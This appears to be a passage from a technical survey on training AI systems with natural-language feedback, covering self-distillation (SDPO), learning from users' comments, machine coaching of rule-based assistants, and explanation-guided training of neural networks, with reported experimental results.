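As in advice distillation, the last step leaves out the advice. With up to 5,000 posts, the method worked at least as well as fine-tuning on summaries the annotators wrote themselves. Scheurer and colleagues also generated 64 summaries and had a model trained on human comparisons pick the best. Human evaluators preferred the result to the annotators' summaries about 50.8% of the time, which is effectively a tie. Collecting the data and running the evaluations cost $40,000, or about $8 per training post, which also covered the annotators' comparisons and the summaries they wrote.

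Step 3 was the weak point. The revision the model picked beat a randomly chosen one 56% of the time, while the longest revision did so 65% of the time. Evaluators may have preferred longer summaries, so part of the gain could have come from length. The models of the time also struggled to follow comments. When asked to delete up to three particular words from a sentence, GPT-3 with 175 billion weights got it exactly right 38.5% of the time, and the version with 6.7 billion did so 8.2% of the time.

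In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined revised answers with rewards. The learner was Llama-3.1-8B, and the coach was a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. They first tried ordinary reinforcement learning on conversations in which the learner made an attempt, received a comment and tried again. The learner got better at using comments, but on most tasks its first attempts were about as good as those of a model trained without comments.

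Their first remedy trains the model to give the revised answer straight away. Each revision $y_1$ counts according to how much better it did than the average first attempt:

$$A = R(y_1) - \overline{R(y_0)}$$

Each revision's reward is its score minus the average score of the first attempts. If 20% of first attempts pass, a correct revision gets +0.8 and a wrong one −0.2. Subtracting the average score of the revisions instead would stop learning whenever every revision passed, which is when the comments are working best.

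Their other remedy is to train the model to predict the coach's comment, alongside the usual reinforcement learning. In a puzzle where some people always lie, for example, a model that can predict the comment "you trusted a liar" for its own wrong answer has learned something about the mistake. The table shows how often the model's first answer was right when it received no comments during the test.

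| Task | Before training | Rewards only | Rewards, with comments in the prompt | Trained on revisions | Trained to predict comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (liar puzzles) | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| Shortest Path | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| MATH500 | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
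| AIME 2024 | 0.025 | 0.058 | 0.025 | 0.088 | 0.083 |

Binary Matrix is the exception, since comments in the prompt were nearly enough. The new methods gained most on puzzles similar to those in training, and much less on the two maths tests, whose questions differed from those in training.

To test whether the content of the comments mattered, Song and colleagues replaced them with a sentence saying only whether the previous answer was correct. Training on revisions then worked clearly worse, so the benefit didn't come just from having a second try. However, the coach was about thirty times the size of the learner, so its comments may have passed on knowledge the learner lacked.

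A model can also learn from comments without rewards. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025), the model learns to write answers that fit a given comment, whether the comment is favorable or critical. Its trainers then ask for answers that would earn praise, collect new comments on those answers, and train the model again. From the new comments, the model learns which of the answers it wrote to earn praise failed to do so.

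### SDPO: rereading the old answer

Self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO) identifies which parts of the original answer the model would have written differently if it had seen the comment first, so it doesn't need a revised answer.

1. The model answers the question $x$ with the text $y$.
2. It receives feedback $f$.
3. The same model, now with the feedback in its prompt, goes through $y$ and computes how likely it would have been to write each token. It generates no new text, so this step is quick.
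4. Training moves the model's predictions without the feedback towards its predictions with it.

The quantity that training reduces is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\;\|\;\pi(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the model's set of probabilities for the next token, given the question and the answer so far. KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is 0 when they are identical. The predictions made with the feedback act as the teacher, and each update treats them as fixed. In effect, every possible token $\hat y$ at every position gets its own advantage:

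$$A_t(\hat y) = \log\frac{\pi(\hat y \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(\hat y \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The advantage is positive if the comment makes the token more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. With invented probabilities, "Don't include n" might work out like this:

| Answer so far | Next token | Probability without the comment | Probability with it | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `list(` | `range` | 0.98 | 0.97 | −0.01 |
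| `list(range(1, n` | `+` | 0.95 | 0.10 | −2.25 |
| `list(range(1, n` | `)` | 0.04 | 0.85 | +3.06 |

The KL term is about 0.002 at the first position and about 2 after the "n", where the mistake is, so nearly all of the update goes there. Nobody had to supply the correct program. Unlike Thinking Machines' method, SDPO doesn't need a better model as the teacher, because the teacher is the learner itself, given a comment.

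The teacher has to change slowly. When Hübotter and colleagues gave the teacher the learner's latest weights, training eventually broke down, and the best accuracy was 36.1%, compared with about 50% for slowly changing teachers.

The main test of SDPO used 131 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench v6, with Qwen3-8B as the learner. The feedback consisted of error messages and failed tests, plus one of the model's own passing attempts at the same problem if it had made any. GRPO raised accuracy from 27.9% to 41.2%, while SDPO raised it to 48.8% and passed GRPO's final score after a quarter as many attempts. SDPO's lead was greater with larger models.

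SDPO uses richer feedback than GRPO and assigns credit more finely. To separate these effects, the researchers averaged SDPO's advantages over each answer, so that every token in an answer got the same credit. This version still beat GRPO, which means that richer feedback helps on its own. Giving each position its own credit worked better, and giving separate credit to the 100 most likely tokens at each position worked best.

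They also varied what the teacher saw:

| In the teacher's prompt | Learner's accuracy after training | Variety of the learner's output (entropy) |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | 39.9% | 0.40 |
| A passing attempt by the model | 42.6% | 0.41 |
| Both | 48.3% | 0.38 |
| Both, and the attempt under review | 44.5% | 0.23 |

The last row is surprising because a human teacher would want to see the attempt. The teacher model scores the attempt token by token in any case, but when its prompt also contained the attempt, the model tended to stay close to it. Even before training, a teacher prompted with the attempt wrote programs with the same test result as the attempt 30% of the time, compared with 10% for a teacher prompted without it. Including the attempt in the prompt then led the learner to explore less. If the attempt is left out, the coach has to write comments that make sense without it,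 such as "don't include n" rather than "the second line is wrong".

### On problems the model hasn't seen

The LiveCodeBench result has a serious limitation because Hübotter and colleagues trained and tested on the same 131 problems, and held back only half of the tests for each problem. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison but kept half of the problems out of training. The table shows how accuracy on those unseen problems changed.

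| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 points | −2.5 points |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 points | −0.5 points |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 points | −9.9 points |

SDPO training raised scores on the practised problems by about 17 to 18 points, even on tests not used in training. The models had learned to solve those problems properly, but they hadn't become better at programming in general. They also produced a narrower range of solutions. With the Qwen3 models, GRPO caught up with SDPO's early lead on the practised problems after about 160 training steps, twice as many as in the original comparison. The 48.8% against 41.2% is therefore evidence that SDPO teaches practised problems quickly, not that it improves coding ability.

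The original tests on science questions and tool use did keep separate questions for testing, and SDPO led on those by 70.2% to 66.6% on average. The re-test suggests that training with SDPO in one field can reduce accuracy in others. After training on chemistry, Qwen3-8B scored 77.7% on chemistry with SDPO and 68.9% with GRPO. But SDPO lowered its accuracy in the other four fields by 16.6 points on average, while GRPO raised it by 1.6 points.

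*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves, with a choice between three actions, that a better-informed teacher can make the learner worse. Suppose three answers are worth 1, 0.5 and 0. The model gives them 2%, 49% and 49% of the time, for an average of 0.265. With a comment in its prompt, it gives them 40%, 10% and 50% of the time, for an average of 0.45. A small SDPO step towards the second set of probabilities lowers the model's average, because the update gives most weight to answers the model already gives often. It therefore mainly pushes the model from the middling answer to the worthless one. The pull towards the best answer is strong but has little effect, because the model almost never gives that answer.

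One possible fix is to use self-distillation and rewards where each works best. *I-SDPO* (2026) uses self-distillation on a question while all attempts fail, and relies on rewards once some succeed. It averaged 70.3% across four science subjects, 4.6 points more than SDPO alone and 13.6 more than GRPO. The evaluation covered only one model and one set of questions, so it doesn't establish whether combining them also prevents the losses in other fields.

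SDPO can also be used to solve a single very hard problem by training on that problem alone. Hübotter and colleagues took nine problems that the untrained model would solve less than 3% of the time when given 64 attempts. With SDPO updating the weights after each batch of attempts, the model found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for independent attempts and 35.6% for a long conversation with the feedback in the prompt. At first the model could hardly ever solve these problems even with feedback in its prompt, but the feedback still helped it improve.

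### What changes when people write the comments

Apart from the annotators of 2023, every coach so far has been a program. SDPO accepts any text as feedback, so a person's comment could replace an error message without any change to the method. But it would be harder for people to provide as much feedback. The SDPO comparison on LiveCodeBench used about 20,000 attempts, which would take one person 333 hours at a minute per comment. People can also misread a program, while error messages are reliable. It makes sense to use tests for whatever they can check and to ask people about the rest, such as whether a summary misses the point.

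People already write such comments without being asked. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had a model sort the user messages in more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 26.5% repeated a request with feedback, such as asking for more detail, and only 1.25% were praise. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B revise its answers in line with these comments, then trained it to prefer the revisions to the originals. When a separate model compared Llama's answers with ChatGPT's original ones, Llama won 32.5% of the comparisons before training and 52.0% after.

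Most of that gain would have come without the comments. When the model wrote new answers without seeing the comments or its old answers, and trained on those, its win rate was 46.3%, so the comments account for about 6 of the 19.5 points. Filtering mattered more, since the gain was only 2.5 points without it. The researchers removed revisions that a reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality examples. Many users' comments are unclear, contradict earlier requests or ask for something harmful.

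*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that the answers a large model revised on its own were better than those it revised using a user's comment, although the comments led to a larger share of changes in substance rather than style. A strong model may already be able to make most of the changes that would improve an answer in general. If so, comments are most useful for providing what it can't infer, such as what a particular user wants.

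*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) applies SDPO directly to users' next messages. In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence and complains, "I said YES or NO only." The complaint makes the extra words less likely, so training discourages them and keeps the "yes". If the next message is about something else, such as a multiplication, the advantages are close to zero and the model learns almost nothing from it, so nobody has to sort the messages first.

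Training on 14,000 real conversations from a collection filtered for feedback raised Qwen3-8B's score from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. These tests are separate from the training conversations, so they don't share the flaw in the LiveCodeBench comparison. With unfiltered conversations, the gains were about half as large, and the score on hard prompts, mainly maths and coding, fell slightly. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on the hard prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish a helpful correction from an attempt to talk the model out of its safety rules.

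A less obvious danger is mistaking a user's politeness for approval. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small models do online shopping tasks by day and trained them each night on the attempts that seemed to have satisfied the user. The users were simulated, and some thanked the model for trying before they gave up. One program for reading their reactions classified these thanks as approval, and three of the five models that relied on it collapsed after learning from failures on the first night. A better version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It kept four of five models close to the level they would have reached by learning from the true outcomes, but only for two weeks. Clear verdicts were scarce, and by day 60 the models were no better than ones that judged their own work.

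In a second setting, customer service, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the model had done what they asked. The program interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the model. A customer who is told that a refund is on its way has good reason to say thank you, so the model should learn from the exchange only after someone has checked that the refund went through.

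## Explaining to systems that reason with explicit rules

It is easier to explain things to a system that reasons with explicit rules than to a language model, because nobody can see directly how a language model has interpreted a reason it is given. A rule-based system stores each reason as a rule that people can read, and it can list the rules behind any decision, so the tutor can see which one to correct.

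### Learning from a single example

In explanation-based generalisation, the learner works out why an example is right and keeps the reason instead of the example. Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, illustrate this with the problem of when it is safe to stack one object on another. The learner starts with four things:

- A definition of the goal. Stacking x on y is safe if y is not fragile or if x is lighter than y.
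- One example. A red box with a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1 sits safely on a blue end table.
- Background rules. Weight is volume times density, the object with the smaller weight is the lighter one, and an end table weighs 5 by default.
- A restriction on the answer. The final rule may use only properties that the learner can easily observe or calculate.

The learner then takes three steps:

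1. It proves that the example fits the definition. The box weighs 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 and the table weighs 5, so the box is lighter and the stacking is safe.
2. It drops every detail that the proof didn't use, such as the colours and the owners of the two objects.
3. It works backwards through the proof to find out how far the remaining details can vary. The volume doesn't have to be 1, as long as volume times density stays below 5. The end table has to stay, because the figure of 5 came from it.

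The result is a general rule:

$$\text{volume}(x) \times \text{density}(x) < 5 \;\text{ and }\; y \text{ is an end table} \;\Rightarrow\; x \text{ is safe to stack on } y$$

A green crate with a volume of 20 and a density of 0.2 weighs 4, so the rule allows it. At a density of 0.3, the crate weighs 6 and the rule doesn't apply. Stacking it might still be safe if the table isn't fragile, but the proof didn't use that part of the definition.

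In the "house" task described earlier, even an ideal teacher needed five examples, because the learner did not know which features mattered. Here the proof shows which features matter, so one example is enough. A learner that only compares examples would also have to consider a vast number of simpler patterns, such as red things on blue things, before it tried multiplying volume by density.

Mitchell and colleagues accept that the new rule follows from what the learner already knew, but argue that the learner has still learned something. They compare it to chess, where anyone who knows the rules knows in principle everything about the game, including the best strategy, yet still has a great deal to learn. Similarly, their program LEX2 knew the legal steps for solving integrals but not when each step was useful. From one solved example, $\int 7x^2\,dx$, it could learn that moving the constant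 outside helps with any integral of the form $\int r_1 x^{r_2}\,dx$, unless $r_2$ is −1. The learner gains speed and a usable form for its knowledge, which helps if it would otherwise have to search for the answer each time.

The reply works only if the background rules are good enough. Mitchell and colleagues describe three ways they can fail. Theories of economics are too incomplete to prove why a share price doubled. The rules of chess are complete, but a proof that an opening move is good would be far too long to carry out. Rules can also contradict each other, as when one rule gives end tables a default weight of 5 and another calculates a different weight for a particular table from its volume and density.

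A tutor can help with the long proofs. DeJong and Mooney (1986), in *Explanation-Based Learning*, imagine a system that knows enough physics to work out how to turn electricity into light. Without help, it would have to repeat something like Edison's search. The hint "try tungsten" makes the search much shorter, and so does watching an expert, because following a solution is far easier than finding one. But a hint also steers the system away from other solutions, such as neon lights, and an expert's wasteful habits can end up in the rule the system learns.

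DeJong and Mooney also show how a proof can help repair a bad rule. A program with the rule that suitcases are easy to lift because of their handles may accept a cup with a suitcase handle across the top. When someone tries to drink from it, their hand is in the way. The learner can trace this failure back through its proof to the position of the handle and narrow the rule, without having to re-examine the parts about the flat bottom or the opening.

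### Coaching a phone assistant

If the background rules themselves are wrong or missing, somebody has to supply better ones. In machine coaching, a person does this by responding to the machine's reasons. Michael (2019), in *Machine Coaching*, presents it as a way to build on McCarthy's advice taker, and describes a phone assistant that starts with six rules:

1. If it is Monday to Friday, it is not a day off.
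2. If it is between 9am and 5pm and not a day off, the user is at work.
3. If it is between midnight and 6am, do not interrupt the user.
4. If the user is at work and in a meeting, do not interrupt the user.
5. If the user is at work, ring quietly.
6. If a call comes in and the assistant may not interrupt, silence the phone.

After any decision, the user can ask why, and the assistant lists the facts and rules it used. If the user gives a counter-reason, the assistant adds it as a new rule, which overrides any older rule it conflicts with. The first two rounds below are Michael's, and the third shows how an exception can have its own exception.

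| What happened | The assistant's reason | The user's reply | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's spouse called during a meeting on Tuesday at 11:30, and the phone stayed silent | Rules 1, 2 and 4: the user was at work and in a meeting | You may interrupt me when my spouse calls | 7. If the spouse calls, the assistant may interrupt (overrides 3 and 4) |
| The phone rang loudly on a Saturday, during a work trip abroad | No rule led to the conclusion that the user was at work | On a work trip abroad, I am at work | 8. If the user is abroad on a work trip, the user is at work (no conflict) |
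| The spouse called while the user was giving a talk, and the phone rang | Rule 7: the spouse was calling | Not while I'm giving a talk | 9. If the user is giving a talk, do not interrupt (overrides 7) |

After the first round, rule 4 still silences calls from everyone except the spouse. When the spouse calls during a meeting, rule 7 overrides rule 4 and the phone rings, but quietly because of rule 5.

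The second reply has the widest effect because "at work" also appears in rule 4. The assistant will now silence calls during a Saturday meeting abroad, which the user never mentioned. This reply is the closest to an explanation in the strict sense, because it gives the assistant a fact from which it can draw other conclusions. The first and third are general instructions with conditions.

Without these conversations, the assistant would have to learn from what the user does. After several calls, it might notice that the user always answers the spouse but draw the wrong conclusion. If all those calls came at night during an overseas trip, dropping rule 3 would fit the evidence just as well as making an exception for the spouse. Ordinary programming would avoid this problem, but the user would have to think of the rules in advance. A coach only has to recognise mistakes, as Michael (2019) argues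 in *Acceptable Explanations through Machine Coaching*.

Experts can also attach reasons to examples before training starts. *Argumentation and Machine Learning* (2024) describes a method by Možina and colleagues in which the reasons take the form "because" or "despite". A bank employee might label a loan as approved because the applicant's income is high, despite a short time in the job. Unlike a coach, who sees the learner's reason before responding, the employee has to guess which reasons the learner needs.

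### What the guarantee requires

Michael sketches a proof that a coached learner can learn rules that its coach rarely objects to. For any small positive numbers $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the coach will object in at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new situations. Learning time grows only polynomially with $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$, the size of each situation and the size of the coach's set of rules.

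The learner stops after a long enough run without objections. If the coach would object to the current rules in at least 5% of situations, the chance of 59 situations in a row without an objection is at most $0.95^{59}$, or just under 5%. Each revision gives the learner another chance of a lucky run, but requiring a run of 149 keeps the total risk below 5% even over 100 sets of rules.

The coach has to meet some demanding conditions:

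- The coach has a fixed set of rules in mind, with a clear order of priority, and can express them in the machine's terms.
- In every training situation, the coach checks the machine's reasons as well as its decision.
- The coach objects if the machine used a rule that the coach doesn't hold, included a rule that did no work, left out one that it needed, or relied on an argument that the coach's own rules would defeat.
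- The situations in training are typical of the ones that will come later.

The coach doesn't have to name the right decision, or pick the best objection when there are several. *Abduction and Argumentation for Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) adds that such counter-arguments can make learning efficient in some cases where labelled examples alone could not. However, the guarantee covers only agreement with the coach, so the assistant will also learn any bad rules the coach has.

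Few people could meet the first condition. *Machine Coaching with Proxy Coaches* (Markos, Thoma and Michael, 2022) used programs as coaches, partly because most people get tired in long sessions and aren't fluent in formal logic. Another reason was that nobody can look up the rules in a person's head to check whether the machine has learned them.

One experiment used 132 hidden sets of rules, each of which gave a yes-or-no answer based on 20 yes-or-no facts. The coach never saw the rules, only up to 700 random situations with the right answers. It then used up to 500 other situations to coach a learner that started with no rules.

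| How the coach chose its advice | Learner's correct answers in new situations |
|---|---|
| Trained a decision tree and gave the whole branch that applied, which makes a narrow, cautious rule | 93% |
| Gave the shortest suitable part of that branch, which makes a broader rule | 93% |
| Trained 20 trees on less data each and gave the narrowest branch that applied | 84% |
| Tried out changes to the learner's rules and favoured those that most improved its score | 80% |

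About 10 to 20 pieces of advice were usually enough for fairly good performance. Some of the remaining errors came from the coach's mistakes. With the first method, the learner agreed with its coach 96% of the time.

These results are good evidence that a few rules can capture most of what a coach knows. They are weaker evidence that coaching works better than labels, because Markos and colleagues didn't compare the coached learner with one trained directly on the same 700 answers. It is also unclear whether hearing the learner's reasons helps. The first coach, as the researchers describe it, used only the learner's answer and did as well as the second, which also used the learner's reason. The rules were also simpler than the phone assistant's, since no rule could use another's conclusion.

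### Missing terms, conflicts and perception

A coach can only use terms that the system already has. The phone assistant can apply rule 9 if the calendar distinguishes talks from meetings, but it can't apply "don't interrupt me when I'm upset" unless the phone can detect when the user is upset.

Conflicts become harder to manage as the number of rules grows. Suppose the user misses a call on a quiet afternoon and replies, "You may interrupt me at work." This becomes rule 10, which overrides rules 4 and 9 because it is the newest, so the phone will ring during the next talk at the office. The user can correct this only after it happens. With 20 rules for interrupting and 20 against, 400 pairs could conflict, and no user will check them all. It would be safer to rerun past situations with each new rule and show the user which decisions change. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle,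 2026) includes a tool of this kind, which checks a drafted rule against a set of cases and reports those that newly pass or fail.

Perception is the hardest thing to put into rules. A rule about crowded rooms can be applied to a photograph only if the system can recognize that the room is crowded, and nobody can write down how to do that. In a later article, Michael proposes using a neural network to turn raw input into concepts, then applying coachable rules to those concepts. Handschuh and colleagues similarly use a language model to extract facts from documents. The model has to quote the passage behind each fact, and the system can reject the fact if the quotation isn't in the document. This catches invented quotations but not passages the model has misread. If the neural network mistakes a meeting for a party, the tutor has to correct the network, because a better rule about meetings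 won't help.

### Turning spoken advice into rules

People give advice in sentences, so a system that reasons with explicit rules needs a way to translate those sentences into rules. *A Coachable Parser of Natural Language Advice* (Ioannou and Michael, 2024) presents a parser that turns conditional sentences into logic. Its translation rules are explicit, so a person can coach the parser too. Most other recent work uses a language model for the translation.

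To handle exceptions, a system needs a logic that can express them. In *LOGicalThought* (2025), the language model writes down which rules override others, for example that a rule about penguins overrides a rule about birds. This is more flexible than always letting the newest rule take precedence. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) uses answer set programming, a logic language that handles defaults and exceptions. On problems that involve these, it reports much better results than with a logic that can't withdraw a conclusion. Most of its performance came from letting the model repeatedly correct its own translations into the language. A short reference guide to the language also worked much better than long documentation.

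The corrections can come from running the rule. In *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* (2026), the model first receives any error message from the logic program. If the rule runs but gives the wrong answer, the model receives both that answer and the correct one. *NL2GenSym* (2025) also runs each new rule immediately in SOAR, an established rule-based system, and uses the result to improve the rule.

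Running a rule doesn't catch every mistake, as some translations in *U-Define* (2026) show. In 13 cases the model used the wrong name for something, such as "mom_external_battery_charger" instead of "mom_takes_battery_charger". A program can catch this by checking names against a list. A lost condition is harder to catch. One user wanted the cook to get a snack during the cooking, but the model's rule required only that the cook get a snack at some point. That rule runs without errors and gives the right answer whenever the snack arrives on time. The best check is probably to ask the user about a case where the two meanings differ, such as whether a snack after dinner counts. Answering that question takes much less effort than writing a rule. *Bootstrapping Cognitive Agents with a Large Language Model* (2024) describes a similar change in robot teaching, where language models have reduced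 the person's job from specifying goals to answering yes-or-no questions.

TellOnce, a system for coding assistants and other AI agents, can create test cases as it translates a user's correction into a rule (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026). A language model first decides whether the correction should last beyond the current task. It then extracts the requested behaviour, where it applies and any exceptions, and revises older rules that conflict. Where possible, it also writes an automatic check, along with examples of obeying the rule, breaking it and cases where it doesn't apply. A separate model call labels these examples without seeing the intended labels, and the system uses the check only if all the labels match.

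Zhou and colleagues tested such rules on 19 coding tasks based on real users' corrections. They drew the rules for this test from other records of such corrections, and the figures are averages over six models.

| What the agent received | User preferences followed |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 31.6% |
| Past corrections from a memory system | 42.5% |
| The relevant rules in plain language | 54.0% |
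| All the rules in plain language | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules with explicit conditions, and checks during the work | 70.1% |

The last condition added both a stricter format and a checker, so the test can't separate their effects. In a larger test of the whole system, simulated users corrected the agents during some tasks, and the agents then worked on new ones without further corrections. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the agents violated 39.2% of preferences on one set of tasks, compared with 81.5% for the best competing method. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, they still violated 68.8%.

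Michael's phone assistant applies every rule it has, so a correct translation is enough to change its behaviour. The agents in TellOnce are language models that read the rules as guidance, and they can break a rule even after repeating it in their plan.

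## Explaining the right answer to neural networks

A neural network has no list of rules for a tutor to read and correct, and it can give right answers for reasons nobody intended. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would be readmitted to hospital. The model learned that asthma lowered the risk, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals had given patients with asthma better care, so those patients had done well in the training data.

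Asthma was an accidental cue, meaning a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data for a reason that may not hold elsewhere. If two cues always point to the same label, a network can't learn from the labels alone which one the tutor meant. An explanation can supply that information, but somebody has to find a way to feed it into the network.

### Four photographs and two rules

*Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) gives the example of a model that has to tell seabirds from landbirds and may rely on the background colour. A very small version of this task has four training photographs.

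| Photographs | Feet | Background | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two seabirds | +1 (webbed) | +3 (water) | +1 |
| Two landbirds | −1 (not webbed) | −3 (land) | −1 |

The background has larger values because it fills most of the picture. The learner calculates a score and answers "seabird" if it is positive:

$$\text{score} = w_f \times \text{feet} + w_b \times \text{background}$$

Training minimizes the squared difference between each score and its label, which is $(1 - w_f - 3w_b)^2$ for every photograph. This is zero whenever $w_f + 3w_b = 1$, so the learner could use only the feet, only the background, or any mixture of the two.

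Ordinary training starts with both weights at zero and changes each one in proportion to the size of its feature. It ends with $w_f = 0.1$ and $w_b = 0.3$, so the background contributes nine-tenths of every score. A seabird standing on land scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and the learner classifies it as a landbird. Training on more photographs of the same two kinds would lead to the same weights.

Now the tutor explains that the background doesn't matter because a seabird is still a seabird on land. One way to use this explanation is to add a penalty, $\lambda w_b^2$, to the error. The total is then zero only when $w_f = 1$ and $w_b = 0$, so the seabird on land scores +1. Adding more photographs like the earlier ones could not have determined these weights.

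### Marking what doesn't matter

Ross and colleagues designed a penalty of this kind for neural networks. A person marks the parts of an input that shouldn't affect the answer, and training then minimises

$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{reasons}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{weights}}$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how heavily the last two terms count.

- $L_{\text{answers}} = -\sum_n \log p_n$ is the usual penalty for wrong answers. $p_n$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class of example $n$.
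- $L_{\text{reasons}} = \sum_{n,i} m_{ni}\, g_{ni}^2$ contains the explanation. $m_{ni}$ is 1 if the person has marked input $i$ of example $n$ as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. $g_{ni}$ is a derivative, which measures how much the network's log probabilities, added up over all the classes, change when that input changes slightly. Unmarked inputs add nothing.
- $L_{\text{weights}}$ is the sum of the squares of the network's weights. Keeping them small is common practice.

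In the bird example, the derivative of the score with respect to the background is $w_b$, which gives the penalty $\lambda w_b^2$. The penalty is the same for every photograph, so the tutor only has to mark one. A neural network can respond to the background differently in each photograph, so the tutor has to mark more of them.

To find out how many images a person must mark to change the rule a network learns, Ross and colleagues made images of 5 by 5 pixels that could be classified by either of two rules. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. With labels alone, the network learned the corner rule every time. It switched to the top-row rule once the researchers had marked the corners as irrelevant on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data. When every training batch contained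 marked images, 50 were enough. With fewer marked images or a weaker penalty for using the corners, the network often used a mixture of both rules.

Marks can also reduce the amount of data a network needs. When the researchers marked everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 without marks. But when they marked only the corners, accuracy was lower than without marks until the data set was large enough, because the marks ruled out the easy rule and left the network with a harder one to learn.

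A test on handwritten digits shows how much an accidental cue can reduce a network's accuracy. Each training image had a small grey square in one corner, and its shade gave away the digit. In the test images the shade was random. The network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, the network did as well as one trained on digits without squares, which scored 96%. They could mark the squares perfectly because they had added them.

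Sometimes nobody knows in advance what to mark. For these cases, Ross and colleagues trained one network, marked whatever it relied on most, trained a second network restricted from relying on it, and so on. An expert then chooses the network with the best reasons for its answers. On the digits, the second network already matched the accuracy of one trained without squares, although some later networks relied on the squares again.

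Hong and colleagues show why penalising every feature that nobody has approved, without consulting an expert, can go wrong. When a common penalty, the sum of the absolute sizes of the weights, is applied lightly to both weights in the bird example, the result is $w_b = 1/3$ and $w_f = 0$, because a small weight on a large feature incurs a smaller penalty than a large weight on a small one. The learner then relies completely on the background. A penalty on squared weights can't strengthen the background cue in this way, but it also shrinks the weights of real causes that nobody has listed. The benefit comes from the tutor's knowledge of which feature is wrong, and a general penalty on weights can't replace that knowledge.

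A newer approach, *StarFT* (2025), fine-tunes models that already have a text interface and discourages them from picking up accidental rules by stating the unwanted cue in words. It reports more consistent results across many tests than earlier methods, which helped on some tests but not others.

### Correcting the network's reasons

Explanatory interactive learning makes marking into a conversation. Its best-known system is CAIPI, by Teso and Kersting, which *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists among systems that let users correct both labels and explanations. It works in rounds:

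1. The learner picks an unlabelled example, predicts its label and shows which parts of the input mattered most.
2. The user corrects the label if it is wrong.
3. If the label is right but the reason is wrong, the user marks the parts that shouldn't have mattered.
4. The program makes copies of the example with those parts changed and the label kept, and adds them to the training data.

In the bird example, the user would see the correct label "seabird" with the water highlighted, and mark the water. The program would then add a copy of the bird on land, still labelled as a seabird. The weights now have to satisfy both $w_f + 3w_b = 1$ and $w_f - 3w_b = 1$, which is possible only if $w_b = 0$, so one copy has the same effect as the penalty. The method also works with any kind of learner because the explanation is added as ordinary training data.

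Michael's phone assistant could list the rules it had actually used, but CAIPI has to estimate the learner's reasons with LIME, a program that alters parts of the input and measures how the prediction changes. These estimates can miss features the learner depends on. In one of Ross and colleagues' tests, a network trained on a mixture of flower and tumour measurements clearly depended on the flower measurements, because its accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they were removed. LIME had named only one important feature, a tumour measurement, so a tutor relying on its output alone would have had nothing to correct.

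Seeing a learner's reasons changes what people believe about it. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), a preprint by Teso and Kersting, describes a study in which 17 students watched a learner's predictions over several rounds. When they saw no reasons, 35% believed it had learned the correct rule. When they saw the same predictions with reasons that kept changing, only 12% did. The difference is four students, so this is weak evidence that people can spot a bad reason. The study doesn't show whether people can correct one well, because the researchers tested the learning itself with simulated users.

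Later, *Improving Neural Model Performance through Natural Language Feedback on Their Explanations* (2021) let people reply in ordinary sentences to a model's written explanation. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed similar methods for teaching new models and debugging existing ones.

### "Tell me why!"

Another approach gives the network the extra task of predicting the explanation. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, tried this with reinforcement learning. Their learner moved around a simulated room with four objects and earned a reward for choosing the odd one out.

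The four objects differed in colour, texture and position, as well as in shape in a two-dimensional room or size in a three-dimensional one. One object might be the only green one, while every other feature came in pairs, such as two triangles and two pentagons. The learner had to compare all four objects to find the odd one, because several could look unique if it compared only three.

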